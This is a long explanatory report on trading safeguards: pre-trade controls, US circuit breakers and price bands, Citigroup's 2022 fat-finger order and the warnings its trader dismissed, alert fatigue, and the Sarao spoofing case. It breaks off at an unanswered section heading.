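Nearly all large trading firms in Europe seem to have pre-trade controls, and regulators' recent complaints are mostly about how firms run them. ESMA and national regulators jointly examined these controls in 2024, two years after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices that began with a Citigroup trader's mistaken order. ESMA found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices varied and were not always robust.

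Much of ESMA's guidance concerns who can override a limit. It distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which are warnings that they can. A limit that the trading desk can lift by itself is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one, and traders must not avoid a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller orders. The EU standard allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This is one of the few cases where the law still requires people to review an individual order.

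ESMA also expects firms to record how often each control triggers and to use those figures when they reset the limits. A limit that never triggers may be too loose to stop anything, and staff may have learned to ignore one that triggers every day. A long series of small adjustments can also change an algorithm's behaviour substantially without any one being large enough to require a new test.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK regulator, the FCA, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA judged that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on the internal server that orders pass through on their way out, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The FCA based its judgment on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, which are useful evidence but weaker than watching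 a control reject a bad order.

Testing was less consistent. The better firms ran their algorithms through simulated periods of market stress and added new episodes as they happened. They then began live trading with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Other firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few kinds of market. Some firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests and poorly understood how the suppliers had developed the algorithms.

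In some cases, responsibility for the pre-trade and post-trade controls was unclear, and the firm had not written it down. Some compliance staff did not understand well how those controls worked, which makes it hard to challenge a trader who wants a higher limit. The FCA confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that two firms had given it attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make the required improvements.

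## Market halts, price bands and cancelled trades

A firm's own limits can stop a faulty program, but they do little when thousands of firms with working programs all want to sell at once. US stock markets therefore have rules that stop or restrict trading for everyone. Computers apply most of these rules, at thresholds that people chose in advance. Regulators and exchanges rewrote the rules after the crash of May 2010, and the new versions have since had two hard tests, on 24 August 2015 and in March 2020.

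### How the halts and bands work

A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading in all US stocks and stock options, whereas CME's five-second pause in 2010 stopped only futures. The circuit breaker triggers when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

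People have changed the thresholds several times, usually just after a bad day in the market. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and FINRA with advisers from trading firms, describes these changes. The first circuit breaker, in 1988, applied when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points, then about 12 percent. By October 1997 the trigger was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only 4.5 percent. The first halt came that month, after a fall that SEC staff thought too small to justify it. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10 percent. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent without a halt, so they lowered the threshold to 7 percent.

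A system called limit up-limit down sets price bands for individual stocks, based on the average price over the previous five minutes. For a company in the S&P 500, the bands are 5 percent above and below that average, so if the average is $100, trading venues must prevent trades below $95 or above $105. For most smaller companies' stocks, the bands are 10 percent above and below, or $90 and $110, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The larger companies' bands double in width in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

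Suppose sellers push the $100 stock down until the best offer on any exchange is $95. The stock then enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If someone buys the shares on offer or the seller cancels, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

A slow fall may never cause a pause, because the bands move too. The system updates them at most once every 30 seconds, and only if the five-minute average price has changed by at least 1 percent. When the average reaches $98.80, the bands become $93.86 and $103.74. If the stock loses 1 percent a minute in steady trading, its price stays about 2.5 percent below the average, and update delays add at most about another 1.5 points. After half an hour the stock has fallen to about $74 without a pause. The bands are meant for sudden moves, and a fall this slow at least gives people time to react.

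There were 97,195 limit states in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a trading day, so roughly nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. Programs probably resolved most of these, because the fifteen seconds allowed before a pause are hardly long enough for a person to find out why a price has moved.

### The halt that did not happen in August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, amid worries about the Chinese economy, SPY was trading more than 5 percent below Friday's close before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). By 9:35 a.m. it was down 7.8 percent, and by 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of the SEC research note.

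The 7.8 percent fall was large enough for a market-wide halt but did not trigger one, because the S&P 500 index itself showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. The index generally uses the latest price from the exchange that lists each stock. The New York Stock Exchange opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and at 9:35 it had opened just 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index was still using Friday's prices. For example, if stocks making up 60 percent of an index open 8 percent lower and the rest still count at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of 4.8 percent.

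So by cautiously opening stocks one at a time, people had in effect disabled the automatic halt for the whole market. It isn't clear that a halt would have helped, since prices turned round within minutes. But the people who wrote the rule had presumably wanted it to respond to the prices at which stocks were actually trading.

The price bands produced 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds) and 220 in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC official Daniel Gray said at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) that only eight companies in the S&P 500 had a halt.

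### Pricing a fund when its stocks aren't trading

Arbitrageurs can keep an exchange-traded fund's price in line with its holdings only if they know what the holdings are worth. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $40 a share on Friday. If a tenth of them by value haven't opened, and could open anywhere between unchanged and 20 percent lower, the arbitrageur can estimate the fund's value only to within a range of 80 cents. If half haven't opened, the range is $4, so a fund that looks $3 too cheap may not be underpriced. The arbitrageur also can't sell a halted stock. In *US Equity Market Structure*, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) blame the breakdown in arbitrage on halts, late openings and the fear that exchanges would cancel trades. They work for BlackRock, which runs some of the funds that did badly, so they had a reason to look for the cause outside the funds.

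This explanation is only partly convincing. Three large funds track the S&P 500 and hold essentially the same stocks, so doubt about the value of those stocks should have affected all three. But SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures, while BlackRock's iShares fund strayed far from it. Trading in the iShares fund paused twice, and between the pauses its spread was more than 250 times its usual width, compared with about six times for the other two, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, also points to a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100. It held no stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so late openings there can't have made its holdings hard to value, but its discount was as large as the iShares fund's.

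Gray also mentioned that funds whose shares changed hands often relative to the fund's size tended to hold up better. Perhaps a fund needs plenty of regular traders before a shock to have any during one, but a correlation from one morning can't establish that.

### Halts that led to more halts

More than half of the halts on 24 August were repeats in the same securities, and about 60 percent came while prices were rising. Of the 462 funds in the Cornerstone analysis, 90 had at least one trading pause, 50 had more than four and one had 11.

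The way trading restarted was probably much of the reason. After a pause, the exchange that lists a security restarts trading in it with a reopening auction, which collects orders and executes them together at one price. If investors are selling 50,000 shares at any price, and others want to buy 20,000 at $94, 20,000 at $93 and 30,000 at $92, the auction price is $92. NYSE Arca, where most exchange-traded funds are listed, put a collar on the auction price to stop it moving too far from the last price. Any orders that the collar left unfilled probably went straight into ordinary trading.

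If a fund worth $40 has paused at $30, and the collar and price bands are both 5 percent, it can reopen no higher than $31.50. Buyers whose orders weren't filled then push it to the upper band at about $33.08, where it pauses again. It reopens at $34.73, pauses at $36.47, reopens at $38.29 and then gets back to $40. Correcting a price that everyone could see was wrong takes three pauses, or at least 15 minutes. Together, two rules that each limit sudden moves keep the price wrong for longer.

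When prices were falling, more than 90 percent of the significant imbalances in these auctions came from market orders, while a similar share came from orders with a price limit when prices were rising. A pause gives people a chance to reconsider, but a small investor who has placed a market order and gone to work is unlikely to use it.

NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* sets out the exchange group's response, which included wider collars and automatic extensions. An extension continues the halt if orders can't be matched within the collar, instead of leaving the excess for ordinary trading. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange had extensions but Nasdaq didn't. The MWCB Working Group found that exchange-traded products without extensions were more likely to pause again soon after a market-wide halt. The exchanges list different products, so this comparison doesn't isolate the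 effect of extensions, but Nasdaq has since added them.

The bands also failed to pause trading in some stocks that fell sharply. On 24 August, shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close, but trading paused in only one of the six. At the time, the bands were twice as wide just after the open, so a stock that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $90 could fall to $81 before reaching the lower band. In February 2020 the exchanges stopped doubling the bands at the open.

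### Four halts in eight trading days

That change came shortly before the pandemic. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days, and each time the market-wide halt worked as the rules specified.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
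| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days, the index later fell below the level at which trading had halted. Lower prices were reasonable because the economy was shutting down, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed. A halt is meant to let buyers and sellers find each other before prices move further.

By that standard the results are encouraging. The Working Group found that volume at the open and in the reopening auctions together was about the same as in a normal January opening. All the S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. More single-stock pauses followed sharp rises than sharp falls. Stock volatility also fell after trading resumed, settling at roughly the level of other days that spring. The Working Group concluded that it settled near January's much lower level, but the report's charts support this only for exchange-traded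 products.

The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, used detailed trading data to study the same halts and found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased afterwards. But Investment Executive reported that bid-ask spreads also widened, which made trading more expensive. Both studies come from organisations that run or represent exchanges, and neither can show what would have happened without the halts. On 18 March, the index fell further when trading resumed and then rallied late in the day, but it might have rallied without the halt.

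More than 28 percent of the stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had at least one trading pause in March, compared with 1.4 percent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

### What people do for 15 minutes

As each fall approached 7 percent, the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call with other exchanges and regulators and kept it going until every stock had reopened. Nobody on the call had to decide whether to halt stocks, because the system that publishes US stock prices compares the index with the thresholds every second and sends a halt message to every venue when one is breached. The message stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 series of options.

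CME didn't receive those messages. Its staff listened for the announcement on the call and then halted stock index futures by hand, about a minute after each breach. Around 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Having people relay the signal made little difference in this case, though prices can move a lot in a minute when the market is falling.

During a halt, traders try to find out whether there is news, work out how much they have lost and how much risk they can still take, and decide what to bid. They can generally enter and cancel orders, although rules differ. Cboe's BZX, for instance, rejected new orders in the securities it lists until five minutes before the scheduled reopening. Members of the Working Group said such differences caused some confusion at the first halt but less at later ones, once people had experienced one.

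The exchange that lists a stock runs the reopening, and other venues wait for it because they can't trade the stock until it has new price bands. On Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, the auction is electronic. On the New York Stock Exchange, a designated market maker helps set the price and has a duty to supply liquidity. Many of these market makers worked on the trading floor until it closed on 23 March. A person on that exchange therefore has some say over the first price after a halt, when volume is high and nobody is sure what stocks are worth.

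In October 2020 CME began reopening its stock index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that traders would have a live price to guide them. It also widened its overnight limit from 5 percent to 7. Futures had been stuck at the old limit before three of the four halts, so traders couldn't use them to judge how far stocks would fall at 9:30.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

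One objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the falls they are supposed to interrupt. Someone who wants to sell $1 million of stock, and expects it to be 2 percent cheaper after a halt, can avoid a $20,000 loss by selling before it. If many people think this way, selling speeds up as the price nears the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence from China that selling had intensified as the market neared a 7 percent limit, and recommended raising the US threshold from 7 to 10 percent. After the first of two US trading halts in October 1997, prices kept falling towards the nearby threshold for the second, and the industry came to suspect that its closeness had added to the selling.

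But in both cases, reaching the next limit would close the market for the rest of the day. Being unable to sell until the next day is much worse than waiting 15 minutes, so these episodes are better evidence about the 20 percent threshold than about the lower two.

The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. The index fell 6.1 percent on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7, and 12.2 percent on 16 March without reaching 13. This is fairly weak evidence, because where a fall stops doesn't show whether selling sped up as the index neared the threshold. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the open, one of them after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush to sell. Only the halt on 18 March followed a gradual fall, over a couple of hours.

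The World Federation of Exchanges looked at traders' behaviour more directly and, according to Global Trading, found that they tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. This is the opposite of the rush a magnet effect would produce, but the evidence comes from the same four days. For now the case against a strong magnet effect at 7 percent is reasonable, but nobody knows whether one would occur at 20 percent, because the index has never fallen that far since the threshold took effect.

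### Taking trades back

Halts and price bands act before a bad trade happens, but exchanges can also cancel a trade afterwards if its price was "clearly erroneous". They can do this because a trade is only an agreement until settlement, when the shares and money change hands, and because members of an exchange accept its cancellation rules as a condition of trading there. Settlement in the United States now takes place one business day after the trade, down from three in 2010.

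Exchanges decide whether to cancel a trade by how far its price was from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the trouble began. They don't consider intent, so Knight Capital could not have trades cancelled just because it hadn't meant to make them. A price test is quick to apply and treats everyone alike, whereas judging intent would require the exchange to take one side's word for what it had meant to do.

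In May 2010, firms had to decide whether to keep trading without knowing which trades the exchanges would later cancel, and this uncertainty drove buyers away when they were most needed. That September, the SEC approved fixed cutoffs. Exchanges would cancel trades at least 10 percent away from the reference price if an event affected five to 20 stocks, and at least 30 percent away if it affected more than 20. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30 percent cutoff applied.

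Published cutoffs remove much of the uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled. But a trader who buys at 15 percent below the reference price may not know how many other stocks are affected, which can affect whether the trade stands. Price bands do more to solve the problem, because if nobody can trade a $100 stock below $95, there are far fewer trades to cancel.

The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades in March 2020 because the trades reached the public record after the market-wide halts had begun, even though their prices may have been reasonable. CME cancelled none of the futures trades made in the minute or so before its staff halted trading. A trader who bought an option in that time and sold futures as a hedge could therefore have had the option trade cancelled but still held the futures position.

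The options exchanges have since worked on responding faster to halt messages, according to a 2022 SEC document on the New York Stock Exchange's rule. Exchanges must also take part in industry-wide tests of the halts and report to the SEC on any real halt.

### Europe leaves more to each exchange

EU law requires each trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price move and, in exceptional cases, to cancel, change or correct trades. Each venue chooses its own thresholds, and the EU has no equivalent of the 7 percent rule that stops every stock market at once. When a stock's price crosses a threshold, the venue typically moves the stock from continuous trading into an auction lasting a few minutes.

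When one European venue halts trading in a stock, other venues don't automatically stop. If the venue matters for the stock's liquidity, it must notify its regulator, and regulators decide whether trading should stop elsewhere too. This system can use different thresholds for each market and stock, and a mistake in one venue's settings doesn't halt trading across Europe. But it relies on officials to coordinate during a fall that may be over in minutes. The lack of coordination between US exchanges' safeguards was a similar weakness in May 2010.

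### Trading through the night

The US price bands and market-wide halts apply only during the main session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The trading firm Optiver complains in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that no coordinated rules apply outside those hours. The gap will matter more from December 2026, when several exchanges plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

The exchange MEMX asked its members in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) whether price bands should apply overnight. On 5 August 2026, the SEC approved a temporary version for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges expect to start using it on 6 December.

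The overnight bands are much wider than the daytime ones and stay fixed overnight. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $100 and that last trade is at $104, it can trade between $80 and $124.80. For stocks that closed at $1 or more, the bands must also be at least $3 from the reference price, so a $10 stock can move 30 percent in either direction. For a fund designed to deliver three times an index's daily return, the bands are set at 60 percent instead of 20.

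Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches an overnight band. The exchange that lists the stock may declare a halt if the bands are making it harder to find a price, and the stock then stays closed until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m. So the SEC has people make this decision overnight, when fewer of them are likely to be watching, while computers make it during the day. The SEC sensibly keeps the stock closed because a reopening auction needs plenty of buyers and sellers, and there may be hardly any at 2 a.m.

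The bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to move freely in response. That leaves five and a half hours without bands before the daytime ones begin. The exchanges plan to study how the overnight bands work and then propose permanent ones.

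## Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. The trader dismissed the 711 warning messages that the bank's system displayed, and a program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. Unlike the e-mails that pointed to the fault at Knight Capital, which nobody acted on, these warnings appeared in front of the person who had made the mistake, before any order reached a market.

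The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large UK banks and investment firms, fined Citigroup's London subsidiary. Their *Final Notices* (both 2024) are the fullest accounts of the order. Citigroup settled both cases, and the two accounts agree on almost everything.

### A number in the wrong box

A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, an index of shares in many countries. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares, so the trader planned to hedge by selling some of them, starting with $58 million of European stocks. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable. At 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

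PTE had one box for the value of a basket in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit cost more than $7,600, so PTE created orders worth $444 billion in total, in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

A second fault kept the trader from noticing the first. To check the order's size, the trader looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The data feed for that price was down, and PTE used −1 instead of showing an error message, which would have been much safer. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

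### Hard blocks and warnings

PTE had both hard blocks and soft blocks, the warnings that traders can override.

| What PTE checked | Hard block | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each stock order | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Number of shares in each stock order | 200 million | None reported |
| Each order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | Missing for orders sent to algorithms | 30 percent |
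| Value of the whole basket | Missing | $100 million |

The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 averaged about $670 million, far too large for a $58 million basket but well under the $2 billion limit.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since May 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, but the bank had never extended the block to its European desk. Another hard block, set at 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, covered only orders that bypassed the bank's algorithms. According to the FCA, either block, if applied, would have stopped every order in the mistaken basket.

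A $4 billion limit still allows large errors. If the trader had used the right box but typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and the system would have issued warnings but not blocked it. Citigroup couldn't easily set the limit much lower, because a desk that hedges billion-dollar client trades sometimes needs large baskets. Preventing costly errors below the limit therefore still depends largely on whether traders take the warnings seriously.

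### One pop-up with 711 messages

At 8:56 a single pop-up box appeared with 711 messages, of which 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest were only warnings. The box showed only the first 18 lines. Reading the whole list would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens and taken almost 12 minutes at one message a second.

The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom. Because of the missing price data, it showed only that PTE could not find the total.

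The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". Traders had to press the same button whether they were overriding one harmless warning or hundreds of serious ones. The trader pressed it without scrolling down, and PTE cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard block.

The trader then had to give final confirmation in a second box, which showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was roughly 3,400 times the intended amount. Poor layout can explain this click much less well than the first, because no long list hid the figure.

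Habit may have contributed to both. In November 2020 a trader on a desk in the same business had closed a PTE pop-up that turned out to matter, explaining that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate, so the bank had little way of knowing whether traders considered the warnings or just cleared them.

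### Fourteen minutes of selling

| Time (UK) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The team that monitors the bank's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave. |
| 8:54 | The trader enters the basket. |
| 8:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms the order. |
| 8:56:40 to 8:56:46 | The covering desk's monitoring system receives 284 alerts about unusually large orders. |
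| 9:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position in a risk system. |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the basket. |
| 9:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk. |
| About 1:30 p.m. | The second team, having had no reply, follows up. |

The orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system. It rejected seven because of missing data and closed markets, and began working through the other 284, worth $189 billion. The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which gave people time to step in because it spread the sales over the rest of the day.

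Each of the 284 alerts was for an order worth more than $25 million, and the monitoring system showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. But the covering desk normally handled outside clients' orders. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. They learned that Citigroup was the cause only after the cancellation, when a senior manager told them. The team they were covering for had been one person short for a year.

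The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so its staff saw only a small part of the problem.

CitiSmart's automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, apparently in most cases because the orders were generating messages too quickly. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15 percent, but it caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

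The trader found the mistake partly by luck, after opening the risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The system showed a short position of $800 million, mostly in European stocks and growing fast, when it should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion.

Cancelling the basket took several attempts and another three and a half minutes, longer than a kill switch is supposed to take. If the $800 million came entirely from the mistaken orders, the algorithm sold roughly $600 million more in that time. The cancellation still mattered a great deal because $24.6 billion of orders remained active, more than 17 times what the algorithm had already sold.

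### An 8 percent fall in Stockholm

The London market was closed for a public holiday, and trading elsewhere in Europe was thin. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8 percent, Belgium's by over 5 percent and the Netherlands' by around 3 percent, according to *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022). Stockholm recovered most of the loss and closed 1.9 percent down, as Finextra's *Citigroup trader triggers European flash crash* reports.

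The fall briefly cut the value of European shares by €300 billion ($315 billion), according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. That is 225 times the value of the shares Citigroup sold. A sale can reduce market value by far more than the sale itself is worth because the new price applies to every share. For example, if a company has 100 million shares and a sale of 10,000, worth about $400,000, pushes the price from $40 to $38, the company's market value falls by $200 million.

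Other traders' programs probably made the fall worse. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was the algorithms and stop orders the mistake had triggered. This is plausible, but the two UK notices don't separate the effect of Citigroup's orders from everyone else's. They say only that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the fall, although the timing leaves little doubt that the sales started it.

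Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, reviewed the trades and saw no reason to cancel any, according to FX Empire's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading*. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an investor whose stop order sold at the bottom could not reverse the trade either. ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said afterwards that the design of circuit breakers might need discussion (Euronews, 2022).

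### Who was to blame

The FCA fined the London subsidiary £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. BaFin (2024), the German regulator, fined Citigroup's German unit €13 million. That unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

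Citigroup's German business said the matter "arose from an individual error", as quoted in Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. The UK regulators agreed that a typing mistake was the immediate cause, but held that the bank's controls should have stopped it. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used PTE since May 2013, the month New York got the block that Europe lacked.

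The Prudential Regulation Authority penalised Citigroup for four years of weak controls, during which it had repeatedly warned the bank. In a little over a year from January 2020, equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in another system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time, and no test followed an order through to the exchange after someone had overridden a warning by mistake.

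The regulators had the better argument. Someone on a busy desk will eventually type a number in the wrong box, and Citigroup needed only 11 days after the incident to add both missing hard blocks.

### Why people dismiss warnings

Most research on ignored warnings comes from medicine, where computers alert doctors to possible problems, such as dangerous drug combinations. Doctors override many of these alerts, a pattern researchers call alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. One is overload, when people have too much to do or must work hard to pick out the informative alerts. The other is desensitisation, when people see the same alert so often that they stop responding to it.

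Citigroup's pop-up could have both overloaded traders and led them to close it without reading, since it was very long and they apparently saw it often. Putting the basket's total value at the top would reduce the overload, but it wouldn't help much with a trader who had learned to close the box on sight. For that, the bank would have to make the box appear less often.

A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept what a computer recommends and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when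 the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With only 30 readings per group, this is weaker evidence than the mammogram experiment.

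The Prudential Regulation Authority called the Citigroup trader "experienced", according to Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures*. This trader, too, relied on a wrong figure from a computer when correct ones were on the same screen. But the percentages from radiology don't apply to trading desks. Mammograms are difficult to read, so an unsure radiologist has some reason to defer to a computer. The trader knew the intended amount and only had to compare two numbers, which should be far easier.

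Serious errors are also much rarer on a trading desk than in the mammogram experiment, where 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. If a trader clears 20 pop-ups a day and one in 10,000 flags a disastrous order, the trader will see one about every two years. Dismissing the pop-up is therefore almost always right, and it quickly becomes a habit.

### What human judgement added

People are often put in a process to notice when something makes no sense. This trader had three chances to do that before the order went out and missed them all. The covering desk then missed the alerts. Staff can also cause the damage when they respond to an alert. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large, but the monitoring staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it up and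 sent part of it again without the matching sale, which pushed up the price and cost the bank $2.7 million.

The same trader who had approved a $196 billion basket recognised at 9:07 that something was wrong. The risk system was a better check than PTE because it showed what Citigroup had actually traded rather than using the number the trader had typed. The trader was also looking for a particular figure in the risk system, not trying to get past a dialog box to finish a job.

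Citigroup could have built a similar check into the confirmation box by asking the trader to type the intended dollar value before showing the total. The computer could then have compared the trader's entry of $58 million with the basket's value of $196 billion and rejected the order. The trader would still have to supply the intended amount, because PTE had no way to determine it. Such a check catches slips in entering an order, but not cases where the intended amount is itself a mistake.

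## Surveillance after the fact

Limits and warnings mainly catch mistakes. Citigroup's basket was thousands of times too large, so a computer could have detected the error before any order left the bank. But a trader who wants to mislead others can keep each order well within the limits, and the deception may show only when someone looks at hundreds of orders together. Finding it is the job of post-trade surveillance, which searches records of past orders and trades for errors or misconduct.

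In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, with spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. They said he had done it on hundreds of days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash.

### How orders that never trade can move a price

The E-mini's order book shows how many contracts traders are bidding for and offering at the ten best prices on each side, but not whose orders they are. Many traders compare the two totals, either themselves or with programs. When offers far outnumber bids, they may expect the price to fall, so they sell or lower their bids.

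Suppose the best bid is 1,165.00 and the best offer 1,165.25, with 4,000 contracts on each side. A spoofer sells 100 contracts at 1,165.00, then places false offers for 2,400 at prices from 1,166.00 to 1,166.75. The order book now shows offers for 6,400 contracts and bids for 3,900. If other traders respond by pushing the price down one point, the spoofer buys back the 100 contracts at 1,164.00. A point is worth $50 a contract, so the profit is $5,000. The spoofer can then buy 100 more, cancel the false offers and sell as the price recovers.

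The 2,400 contracts probably won't trade, because buyers take the cheaper offers first. But a sudden large purchase could fill the order, leaving the spoofer short 2,400 contracts and losing $120,000 for every point the price rises after that.

Sarao wanted software that would keep his large orders from being filled. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), he e-mailed his broker in June 2009 for help programming a function to cancel an order if the market came close to it. He also told the supplier of his trading platform that if someone bought two contracts from an order for 500, he wanted the other 498 withdrawn immediately. The finished program generally kept several large sell orders at least three price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved.

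Honest traders routinely cancel orders, so a cancelled order alone does not prove dishonesty. The CFTC compared the program's orders with other traders' orders on 12 days it had chosen as examples.

| | Sarao's program | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average order size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average changes per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without any trade | Over 99 percent | Under 49 percent, for orders of similar size |

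### Sarao's orders on 6 May 2010

Sarao first ran the program that day at 10:20 a.m. Eastern time, for about six minutes. He switched it on again at 12:17 p.m. and left it running until 2:40. It maintained five sell orders of 600 contracts each and added a sixth at 2:13. It changed or replaced these orders more than 19,000 times, or over twice a second, and they made up 20 to 29 percent of all the contracts on offer. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also manually placed 135 sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled all but three before they traded.

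Sarao made $879,018 on the day of the Flash Crash, according to the charges reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015). He changed orders covering more than 20 million contracts, while the rest of the market changed orders covering fewer than 19 million, counting a contract again each time its order was changed.

Other traders saw only the total at each price, so they could not tell at the time how much of it came from one account. With the exchange's order records, investigators can rebuild the order book as it stood at any moment and calculate that share. An outside expert and analysts from a consulting group examined Sarao's orders for the prosecutors. His e-mails supplied evidence of his intent, which is hard to establish from orders alone.

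### Did he help to cause the crash?

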